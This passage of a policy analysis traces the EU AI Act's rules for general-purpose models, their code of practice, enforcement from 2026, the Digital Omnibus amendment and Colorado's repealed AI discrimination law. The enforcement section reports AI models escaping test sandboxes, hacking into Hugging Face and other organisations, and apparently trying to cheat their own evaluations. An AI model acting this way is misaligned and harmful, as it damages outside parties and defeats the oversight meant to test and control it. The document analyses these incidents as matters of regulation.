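The Commission had tied most duties to a system's "intended purpose", so a developer that sold a model without specifying a purpose could argue that the duties did not apply. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2021, proposed in its November draft that putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself bring the system under the Act. Instead, a company that gave the system a regulated purpose would become the provider and take on all the duties.

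That would have made European software firms responsible for flaws in models they had not built and could not inspect. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US-based organisation that works on extreme risks from technology, argued early on that the Act should cover the original developers. Although FLI's wider mission concerns catastrophe, much of its case in Brussels was about which company in the supply chain could fix a defect.

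France took over the presidency in 2022 and reversed the Slovenian approach. Its May draft applied several requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and technical documentation, to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The Czech presidency kept the principle in the Council's final position of December 2022 but weakened it. The Commission would decide later how the requirements applied, and a developer could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith.

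Developers resisted even the Council's effort to extend product-safety duties up the supply chain. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022 and published by *Time* magazine the following year, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The Council was still concerned with harm from products such as biased recruitment tools, which might now be built on another company's model, and neither side was arguing about catastrophe at this stage.

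### ChatGPT, the Parliament and three governments

The member states had already been arguing about general-purpose AI for a year when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before ministers adopted the Council's position. ChatGPT was therefore not the only reason the Act gained a chapter on general-purpose models. Its release mattered more in the Parliament, where negotiators became willing to regulate the model itself, regardless of how customers used it.

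Two camps with very different worries wanted the AI Act amended to cover general-purpose models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. A dozen members of the European Parliament, including the lead negotiators Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, replied in April that they shared some of the letter's concerns and would write rules for such models. The same month, the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social harms of AI and the power of technology companies, published a brief whose more than 50 signatories demanded that the Act cover general-purpose AI and prevent developers from escaping responsibility with a disclaimer. One signatory was Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, who had just criticised the pause letter for dwelling on hypothetical future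 dangers.

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its text would have required every developer of a "foundation model", the term then used for large models that others can adapt, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers would also have had to involve independent experts and register their models in an EU database. The text had no computing threshold, so a small company would have faced the same duties as OpenAI.

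That breadth was lost in the negotiations with the Council. In October 2023 the negotiators moved towards tiers, with light duties for all developers and stricter ones for the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy then opposed binding rules for foundation models at any tier, and talks broke down on 10 November. About a week later the three governments circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", initially without sanctions. They argued that the risk came from how people applied AI and that untested rules would hold back European companies. Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg had made similar arguments in their lobbying, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022.

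The Parliament's negotiators refused to rely on self-regulation, and they reached a deal with the Council late on 8 December, after three days of talks. The Parliament got binding duties enforced by fines, while the three governments got a top tier narrow enough to spare most European developers and a code as the main way to comply. Under the advocacy coalition framework, the Parliament won, because whether to bind developers at all was a policy core question and the choice of a code was mostly a secondary one.

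Parliament gave up its proposal that every foundation-model developer assess risks to rights, and the deal left most developers with duties on documentation and copyright. Because the stricter duties now applied only to the most capable models, legislators needed a reason to treat capability itself as dangerous, and the catastrophic-risk framing provided one. That framing had become familiar in governments in autumn 2023 through the US executive order of 30 October and the British summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park two days later. It is hard to establish how much either event influenced the negotiators.

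### Systemic risk and the computing threshold

The Act calls the danger in the top tier "systemic risk" and defines it in Article 3. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those shown by the most advanced models. This threshold rises as the leading models improve. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the companies that build on the model.

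Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. For language models, a common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, while training one with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above it.

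The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results or how many businesses use it. This flexibility partly addresses Oldenburg and Papyshev's complaint about equating computation with danger, because under the Act a large training run creates only a presumption.

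In December 2023 the Commission expected the Act's training-compute threshold to capture GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. A fixed threshold captures more models every year, but the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the threshold will match that definition less and less unless the Commission uses its power to change it.

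All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
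- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces these duties by supervising model providers directly. National authorities enforce most high-risk rules, including those for CV screening, and many governments have been slow to organise these authorities. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact points by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

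Article 55 gives little detail about what counts as a good evaluation or when a risk is low enough. A code of practice supplies that detail, and providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. According to the European Parliament timeline, the Commission had not requested one as of October 2026. Only a standard carries a presumption of conformity, so a company that follows the code has useful evidence of compliance but less legal protection than a standard would give it. The Commission nonetheless presents the code as a practical tool comparable to a standard. A company that declines to sign has to show the AI Office another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

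### The dispute over the code's list of risks

The AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a prominent voice on catastrophic risk, chaired the group on technical mitigation. The developers had separate workshops with the chairs, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave the largest companies an advantage.

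The first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the automation of AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, cut the mandatory list to four and moved discrimination to a second list of risks for "potential consideration". That list also covered other harms to fundamental rights, such as violations of privacy and freedom of expression. A developer who signed the code would always have to assess whether its model could help somebody build a biological weapon, but could largely decide for itself whether to assess the model's effect on minorities.

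Digital-rights organisations objected. The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe) argued that making assessment optional put risks to fundamental rights in a lower class. Reporters Without Borders left the process because the draft neglected the right to reliable information. Several lawmakers who had negotiated the Act, including Benifei, wrote to the Commission that the drafters were using a voluntary code to narrow the text the legislature had agreed.

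Those who wanted discrimination treated as a systemic risk had a good legal case. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights, and one of its recitals, which explain its purpose, gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example of such a risk. They also had a practical argument. If a model has learned to associate certain names with poor job performance, it carries that bias into every recruitment product built on it, and an employer using one of those products has no realistic way of detecting it.

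The drafters defended the shorter list by citing a different part of the definition, which requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. A simple scoring formula can discriminate, so discrimination does not require a very capable model. It also depends heavily on how an organisation uses the model, and the Act's high-risk rules and existing discrimination law already cover many of those uses. Help with a biological weapon, by contrast, becomes a serious worry only when a model can provide more than an ordinary search would.

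Both readings are defensible, but the drafters applied theirs unevenly. They kept manipulation on the mandatory list, although a fairly weak model can also manipulate people and the harm also depends on who uses it. Their reliance on the high-risk rules is also harder to justify now that the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 at the earliest. For now, the code does not require developers of a biased model to treat discrimination as a systemic risk, and the product rules do not yet apply.

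The final code, published on 10 July 2025, kept the four risks and went some way towards meeting the objections. Its chapter on safety and security handles the two groups differently:

| | Specified risks | Other possible systemic risks |
|---|---|---|
| What they are | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Any risk to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
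| What a signatory must do | Always treat them as systemic and assess them in full | Follow a set procedure to decide whether the model poses any, and assess those it identifies |

A signatory must consider fundamental rights, but it can conclude that its own model poses no systemic risk to them, and it then has nothing further to assess. The rights groups therefore obtained a procedural requirement rather than the duty they had wanted.

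The code leaves a comparable judgement about catastrophic risks to developers. Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them, and goes ahead only if the model meets them. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office a report on its evaluations and safeguards. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are stricter. A signatory must send an initial report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten days for a death.

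Twenty-six companies had signed the code of practice by early August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had lobbied against binding rules less than two years earlier, also signed. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers did not sign either. The number of signatories suggests that companies that already tested their models for dangerous abilities found the duties tolerable. They probably found four familiar risks easier to accept than an open-ended inquiry into discrimination, although their signatures do not prove this.

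### The split within civil society

*Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, a conference paper by Fenner (2026), examines disputes of this kind. According to its abstract, it reconstructs the arguments of two very active organisations that represent a wider division. Established digital-rights groups treated fundamental rights as the most pressing issue in the AI Act, while newer, mostly US-based groups that specialise in AI concentrated on existential and systemic risks. Because civil society has little room to influence EU policy, Fenner thinks one conception of risk will probably prevail over the other.

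In the abstract of another version of the paper, Fenner argues that institutional, organisational and financial factors explain the groups' different framing strategies. This complements the ACF's emphasis on belief. A group whose funders care about extinction and a group that grew out of campaigns against surveillance would probably write different submissions even if their staff agreed. Neither abstract names the organisations or gives evidence about which of them influenced the law, and two cases are more useful for illustrating a division than for measuring it.

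Fenner's expectation that one camp would win fits the code better than the Act. In 2023, both camps could support the same chapter of the Act. The code's drafters later had to choose between them when deciding which risks every signatory must assess.

The losing side still has a formal role, though only an advisory one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, a rights group, as one of its two co-chairs. The same issue, published by FLI, describes an open letter in which AI-safety organisations, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, ask EU leaders to enforce the model rules in full, which would use powers that already exist.

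### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. That year ended on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, and notes that refusing a request for information is an offence of its own. The powers form a ladder, and so far the AI Office has publicly used only the bottom rung:

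| Power | Article | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | 91 | From 24 August 2026 |
| Evaluate a model and obtain access to it | 92 | None |
| Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | None |
| Fine the provider | 101 | None |

The rights framing also appears here. When the Commission announced the new phase, it said that providers of the most advanced models must address risks from cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). This list follows the Act's definition more closely than the code's list does, and it leaves the AI Office room to question a developer that has dismissed rights risks too quickly.

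In July, just before the Act's enforcement powers took effect, two OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on their own evaluation. The unit that would have to deal with such cases had 36 people. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and in September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

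The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Until then, Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how laboratories stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

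By September the Commission's tone had hardened. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier telling the providers to "get their house in order" and mentioning the power to recall models. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Uuk reports that the Commission later also asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

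The main legal obstacle is that the models were being tested, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replies that the Act is product legislation built on concepts such as "placing on the market", and that experts have not agreed how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

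The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system in its intended setting, which hardly describes an unintended break-in to Hugging Face's servers. The Commission has a stronger argument if the model involved was already on sale in the EU, because the developer then had Article 55 duties for it regardless of its other uses of the model. Cornelißen notes that Regnier's colleagues would not say which versions were available in the EU.

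The difficulty comes from the product-safety template the Commission chose in 2021. Product law can reasonably wait until a toy is sold, because the toy can hurt a child only after it leaves the factory, but a capable model can do damage while it is still in the laboratory. The template provided an enforcer and sanctions for catastrophic risk, as it had for rights claims, but its rules begin to apply at a point poorly suited to the danger.

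Compliance with reporting duties has also been patchy. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Benifei told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. The signatories of the safety groups' open letter say that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check those declarations.

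On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open before the end of the month. If the Commission opens them, the companies will probably raise the testing exemption, and the EU's courts may have to decide whether the Act covers a model that causes harm before it has been sold.

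## What the 2026 amendment of the EU AI Act postponed and what it kept

The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the day the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed the high-risk rules. This first revision of the AI Act is a good test of which duties last, because once the Commission had proposed amendments, the European Parliament and the Council were able to rewrite other parts of the Act too, and did so.

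### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, less than sixteen months after the AI Act entered into force. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) describes the wider package as a way to let companies spend less time on compliance and more on innovation.

The Commission proposed that the rules for high-risk systems should start to apply only after it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready. They would apply six months after that confirmation for stand-alone systems, such as CV-screening software, and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products, such as toys. Without confirmation, they would apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an article-by-article history by the law firm Cuatrecasas, records that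 the Parliament and the Council both rejected the condition and made these two dates fixed. This gave companies certainty and ruled out an earlier start.

The Commission did no separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, reports the Commission's estimate that the changes could save companies up to €429.5 million a year. Just over half of that came from ending the "AI literacy" duty, which requires companies to make sure their staff understand the AI they work with. The later dates for high-risk systems accounted for between €68 million and €204 million.

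In March 2026 the Council and the Parliament adopted their negotiating positions. Both added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, which the Commission had not proposed. The Parliament also wanted to leave AI in all regulated products mainly to the safety laws for each sector. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May that limited this change to machinery. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

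### What moved and what stayed

| Rules | Start date in the 2024 Act | Start date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
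| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV screening | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

For some systems, the delay will last much longer than sixteen months. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves the cut-off to the new dates and clarifies that the exemption covers a whole type and model. If the CV-screening firm sells its program to one employer in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies to other employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. It might lose the exemption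 if it redesigns the program to remove a bias. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

Under the advocacy coalition framework, a later deadline is normally a secondary concession. A permanent exemption for products sold before the deadline is closer to the policy core, because it determines which applicants the law protects.

The amendment also postponed some of the rights provisions that campaigners had won in the original negotiations. It kept the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some companies wanted to abolish, but no deployer has to carry one out before December 2027. It did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86. However, that right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a rejected applicant probably cannot use it yet.

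Other amendments changed the duties themselves. The Act required providers to register a system in the public EU database even if they had decided that its listed use was not high-risk. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement, but the Parliament and the Council kept it and shortened the entry, which no longer has to give the reasons for the decision or the countries where the system is on sale. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights must now request a company's documentation under the Act through the market surveillance authority, though they keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

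The amendment moved machinery to a different part of the Act, where most of the high-risk rules do not apply directly. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation by August 2028. The amendment calls these "health and safety requirements", which suggests that a factory robot will still have to be safe. It is less clear how far the requirements will cover bias or the monitoring of workers.

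### Competitiveness, missing standards and lost protection

The Commission and the legislators justified the delay mainly on the grounds that the standards and national authorities needed for compliance were not ready on time. According to the recitals, this had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and the amendments would not lower the level of protection. Companies that test and certify products confirmed part of this. Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* quotes Hanane Taidi of their association, the TIC Council, as saying that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming authorities, and that without those authorities governments could not approve any assessment bodies. By missing that deadline, governments that voted for the delay in the Council had helped to cause it.

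Industry groups combined this argument with one about competitiveness. CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* (2026), a statement from a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, calls the delay "the bare minimum" while standards are missing and regrets that the registration duty survived. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies and manufacturers, celebrated the machinery deal with the slogan "Draghi 1, Red Tape 0". The slogan refers to Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, who had warned in a report that excessive regulation was holding back European companies. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that a typical small manufacturer will save up to €600,000 in the first year. The Commission's original impact assessment had put the maximum cost of compliance at €10,000 per company, a figure the Commission now accepts may have been too low.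 The two figures may not measure the same thing, but the gap suggests that little was known about what compliance would cost, because the rules had never applied.

*EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), by BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, points out that people applying for jobs, loans or insurance must wait until December 2027 before companies have to show that the AI they use is safe. BEUC was relieved that toys and medical devices had stayed within the Act. But its *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) warns about a new power for the Commission to limit the Act's high-risk duties where sector laws offer equivalent protection. The Omnibus forbids any reduction in overall protection, but the effect of that condition will depend on how the Commission compares the protection in a sector law, such as the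 one on lifts, with that in the AI Act.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by a network of digital-rights groups with Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others, urged members of the Parliament to vote against the amendment. The groups objected mainly to the precedent, arguing that if companies can get rules reopened before the rules apply, implementation becomes "a de facto second legislative arena". They thought the Commission should have dealt with the missing standards by providing guidance and money for the authorities. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), from a group that works on civic freedoms, added that providers now have a reason to rush non-compliant systems onto the market before December 2027.

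The Omnibus also brought the right to non-discrimination into conflict with the right to privacy. The 2024 Act let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to check for bias. The amendment extends this permission to other AI systems and models, where strictly necessary, and calls detecting bias a substantial public interest. EDRi objects on privacy grounds that the change will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development.

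Some critics thought the amendment did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". That description fits the stand-alone systems quite well. The requirements for CV screening, for example, are much the same as before, so companies that found them excessive have gained little besides time.

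### The new bans

The two new bans were largely a response to users of the social network X generating thousands of sexualised images of women and children with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. One covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material depicting an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and the other covers child sexual abuse material.

A provider breaks the rules if it sells a system intended for this purpose. It also breaks them if it sells a system without adequate safeguards and such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical changes. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to make such material. An image generator that a skilled user can force to produce fake nude pictures is therefore not automatically illegal, but one that produces them on request with no effective filter is.

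The legislators justified the bans almost entirely in terms of rights. The recitals refer to dignity, privacy and the rights of the child, and describe non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence, particularly against women. But the legal test for general-purpose tools comes from product safety. It depends on what misuse a maker should have foreseen and whether its precautions were adequate. The rest of the Act also combines rights with product safety, but here a system that fails the test cannot be sold at all.

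Opposition to the bans was weak. In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), fifteen industry associations supported them in principle but asked for lighter rules almost everywhere else. Digital-rights groups were the sharpest critics. EDRi agreed that the harm was severe but feared that loose definitions would lead companies to remove lawful material, including material from sex workers and sexual-health educators. It also objected that the Act already had a yearly review for adding bans, with time for consultation, and that legislators had ignored other gaps, such as emotion recognition in policing and migration.

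The AI Office will enforce the bans against some of the largest providers, because the Omnibus gives it sole responsibility for most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model and for AI built into very large online platforms. Grok on X appears to meet both conditions. The office therefore has to police fake nude pictures as well as question developers about loss of control.

### Did catastrophic risk beat rights?

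By December 2026 the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of their tests, but the high-risk rules meant to protect job applicants had not yet taken effect. This may suggest that the EU chose catastrophic risk over rights.

The general-purpose chapter gives this reading some support. Armangau reports that when the proposal came out, CCIA complained that it had missed the chance to raise the "outdated" computing threshold for models with systemic risk. The final text kept the threshold. The main change to the chapter was procedural. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal implementing act, although developers can still rely on a code that regulators have found adequate. The chapter's duties therefore survived the revision, but this was a limited test because the fiercest lobbying was about machinery and the dates for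 the high-risk rules.

The rest of the evidence fits the reading badly. The chapter that kept its dates also requires ordinary model developers to document their models and adopt a copyright policy, which has nothing to do with catastrophe. The delay also applied to AI in toys and medical devices, where the main danger is physical injury, so it postponed safety protections as well as rights protections. And the new bans show that a rights claim could still lead to a binding duty during a campaign for deregulation. A scandal and a narrow practice to prohibit helped, as they had with the original bans, which Kaminski and Selbst traced to news stories. The new bans do nothing for job applicants, so they don't make up for the delay, but they are evidence about what kind of rights claim succeeds.

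Missing standards explain more of the delay for high-risk systems. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and companies had no settled way to prove that a high-risk system complied. General-purpose models had no harmonised standard either, but their developers had the code of practice, which came out three weeks before the duties began. Companies needed usable instructions, whether or not these were harmonised standards, and the Commission might have produced more of them for high-risk systems in time. The shortage made a delay easy to defend, but a delay was not the only option.

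Another explanation, that legislators seldom withdraw duties that already apply, fits the general-purpose duties but not two others. The general-purpose duties had been in force for almost a year when the Omnibus was adopted, and many developers had already organised their work around them. But the AI literacy duty had applied since February 2025, and the Omnibus still weakened it. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, without guaranteeing any particular level. The duty to mark AI-generated content had not started, and its code of practice was unfinished, yet it kept its date for new systems. Existing systems got only four extra months, although industry had asked for twelve.

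The number of companies that a duty burdens seems to fit all these cases better. AI literacy applied to every company that used AI, and the high-risk rules reached employers, banks, hospitals and manufacturers across Europe. Siemens and the Dutch company ASML spoke for machinery makers, according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and EDRi describes intense pressure from the German government. The general-purpose and marking duties fall on far fewer companies, many of them American. This explanation is an inference from a handful of provisions, and nobody has shown that legislators reasoned this way. If it is correct, duties that protect rights are at a disadvantage however persuasive the case for them is, because discrimination can occur wherever an organisation makes decisions about people, so a law against it has to bind a great many organisations.

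The high-risk rules now have a fixed start date, as they did in 2024. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard by October 2026, on quality management, and were still working on the others. If those are late again, the companies that wanted this delay can use the same argument to ask for another.

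## Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law and its repeal

Colorado adopted the closest American counterpart to the EU's high-risk rules in May 2024, the same month that EU governments gave the AI Act final approval. Senate Bill 24-205 aimed to prevent discrimination by AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Colorado postponed the law before it applied, as the EU later did with its high-risk rules. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with one that dropped the requirement for companies to guard against discrimination.

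### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined "algorithmic discrimination" as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. The word "impact" matters because a program can harm one group more than another without anyone intending it, and the law regulated AI systems regardless of intent (The Colorado Sun, 2024). Older discrimination law already covers unintended effects in some areas, including employment, so the bigger change was that companies had to look for discrimination before anyone complained.

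The law covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a "consequential decision" or were a substantial factor in one. Consequential decisions were those about education, employment, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Like the AI Act, the law split duties between the company that develops a system and the organisation that deploys it.

Suppose an online lender with 200 employees licenses a credit-scoring program and turns down a Denver resident because of a low score. The 2024 law would have required the lender to:

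- use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination
- run a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
- assess the program's impact every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change, including any risk of discrimination and what the lender had done about it
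- notify the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, within 90 days of discovering that the program had discriminated

The developer had its own duty of reasonable care. It had to tell the lender how it had tested the program for discrimination, and warn the attorney general and all its known customers if it learned that the program had probably discriminated.

Colorado's law was stricter than the AI Act in one respect. It would have required an impact assessment from most deployers with 50 or more employees, including an ordinary private company that screens CVs, whereas the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from only a few kinds of deployer.

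The bill's main sponsor, the Democratic Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, presented it as a civil-rights measure. But it imposed risk-management duties, so compliance depended on whether a lender had managed a risk sensibly rather than whether it had treated somebody unlawfully. If the lender had completed the required steps, the law presumed that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. A lender also had a defence if it found and fixed a violation through its own testing and followed the NIST framework or an equivalent. A rejected applicant could not sue under the law.

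The risk-management approach did suit discrimination in one respect. Discrimination often shows only in a pattern across many decisions, and a lender can compare thousands of them while a rejected applicant sees only one.

### From signature to repeal

Rodriguez had worked with James Maroney, a state senator in Connecticut, on identical bills that other states could copy. TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that the plan failed just before the final votes, when Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, announced that he would veto Maroney's version. The administration of Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, asked Rodriguez to settle for a task force. The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill had too few guardrails. Rodriguez went ahead with the bill, which passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7.

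The Consumer Technology Association and other industry groups urged Polis to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He signed it on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". In his letter to legislators, which Pluribus News quotes, he complained of a "complex compliance regime" and urged them to "significantly improve" the law before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Less than a month after the signing, and about twenty months before companies had to comply, Polis, the attorney general, Phil Weiser, and the law's sponsor, Rodriguez, jointly promised to revise it. Among other changes, they wanted to move from disclosure in advance to investigation after the fact.

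Agreeing on the changes took much longer. Amendments failed in the 2025 regular session. Polis then called a special session for August, partly to deal with the AI law, but legislators could agree only on a new start date of 30 June 2026. In October 2025 he convened a working group to try again.

In April 2026 xAI asked a federal court to block the law. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the law, reports that xAI relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The law's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded using AI to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, so xAI could argue under equal protection that the state permitted some unequal treatment while forbidding the rest. The US Department of Justice, which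 was backing a wider federal campaign against state AI laws, moved to join the case.

Weiser and xAI filed a joint motion to suspend enforcement, and the court granted it on 27 April. The working group's proposals reached the legislature on 1 May as Senate Bill 26-189. Large majorities of both parties voted for the bill, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

### The rejected applicant under both laws

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the term "high-risk" and covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. To meet that test, the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. For example, a credit score qualifies if it leads a lender to reject an applicant. Decisions about legal services no longer count as consequential.

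| | 2024 law (never applied) | 2026 law (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Lender and developer must use reasonable care | No such duty |
| Risk-management programme | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after substantial changes | Not required |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Not required |
| What the developer tells the lender | Uses, limits, training data and how it tested for discrimination | Uses, limits, known risks, training data and instructions for human review |
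| Notice before the decision | Normally given directly to the applicant | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
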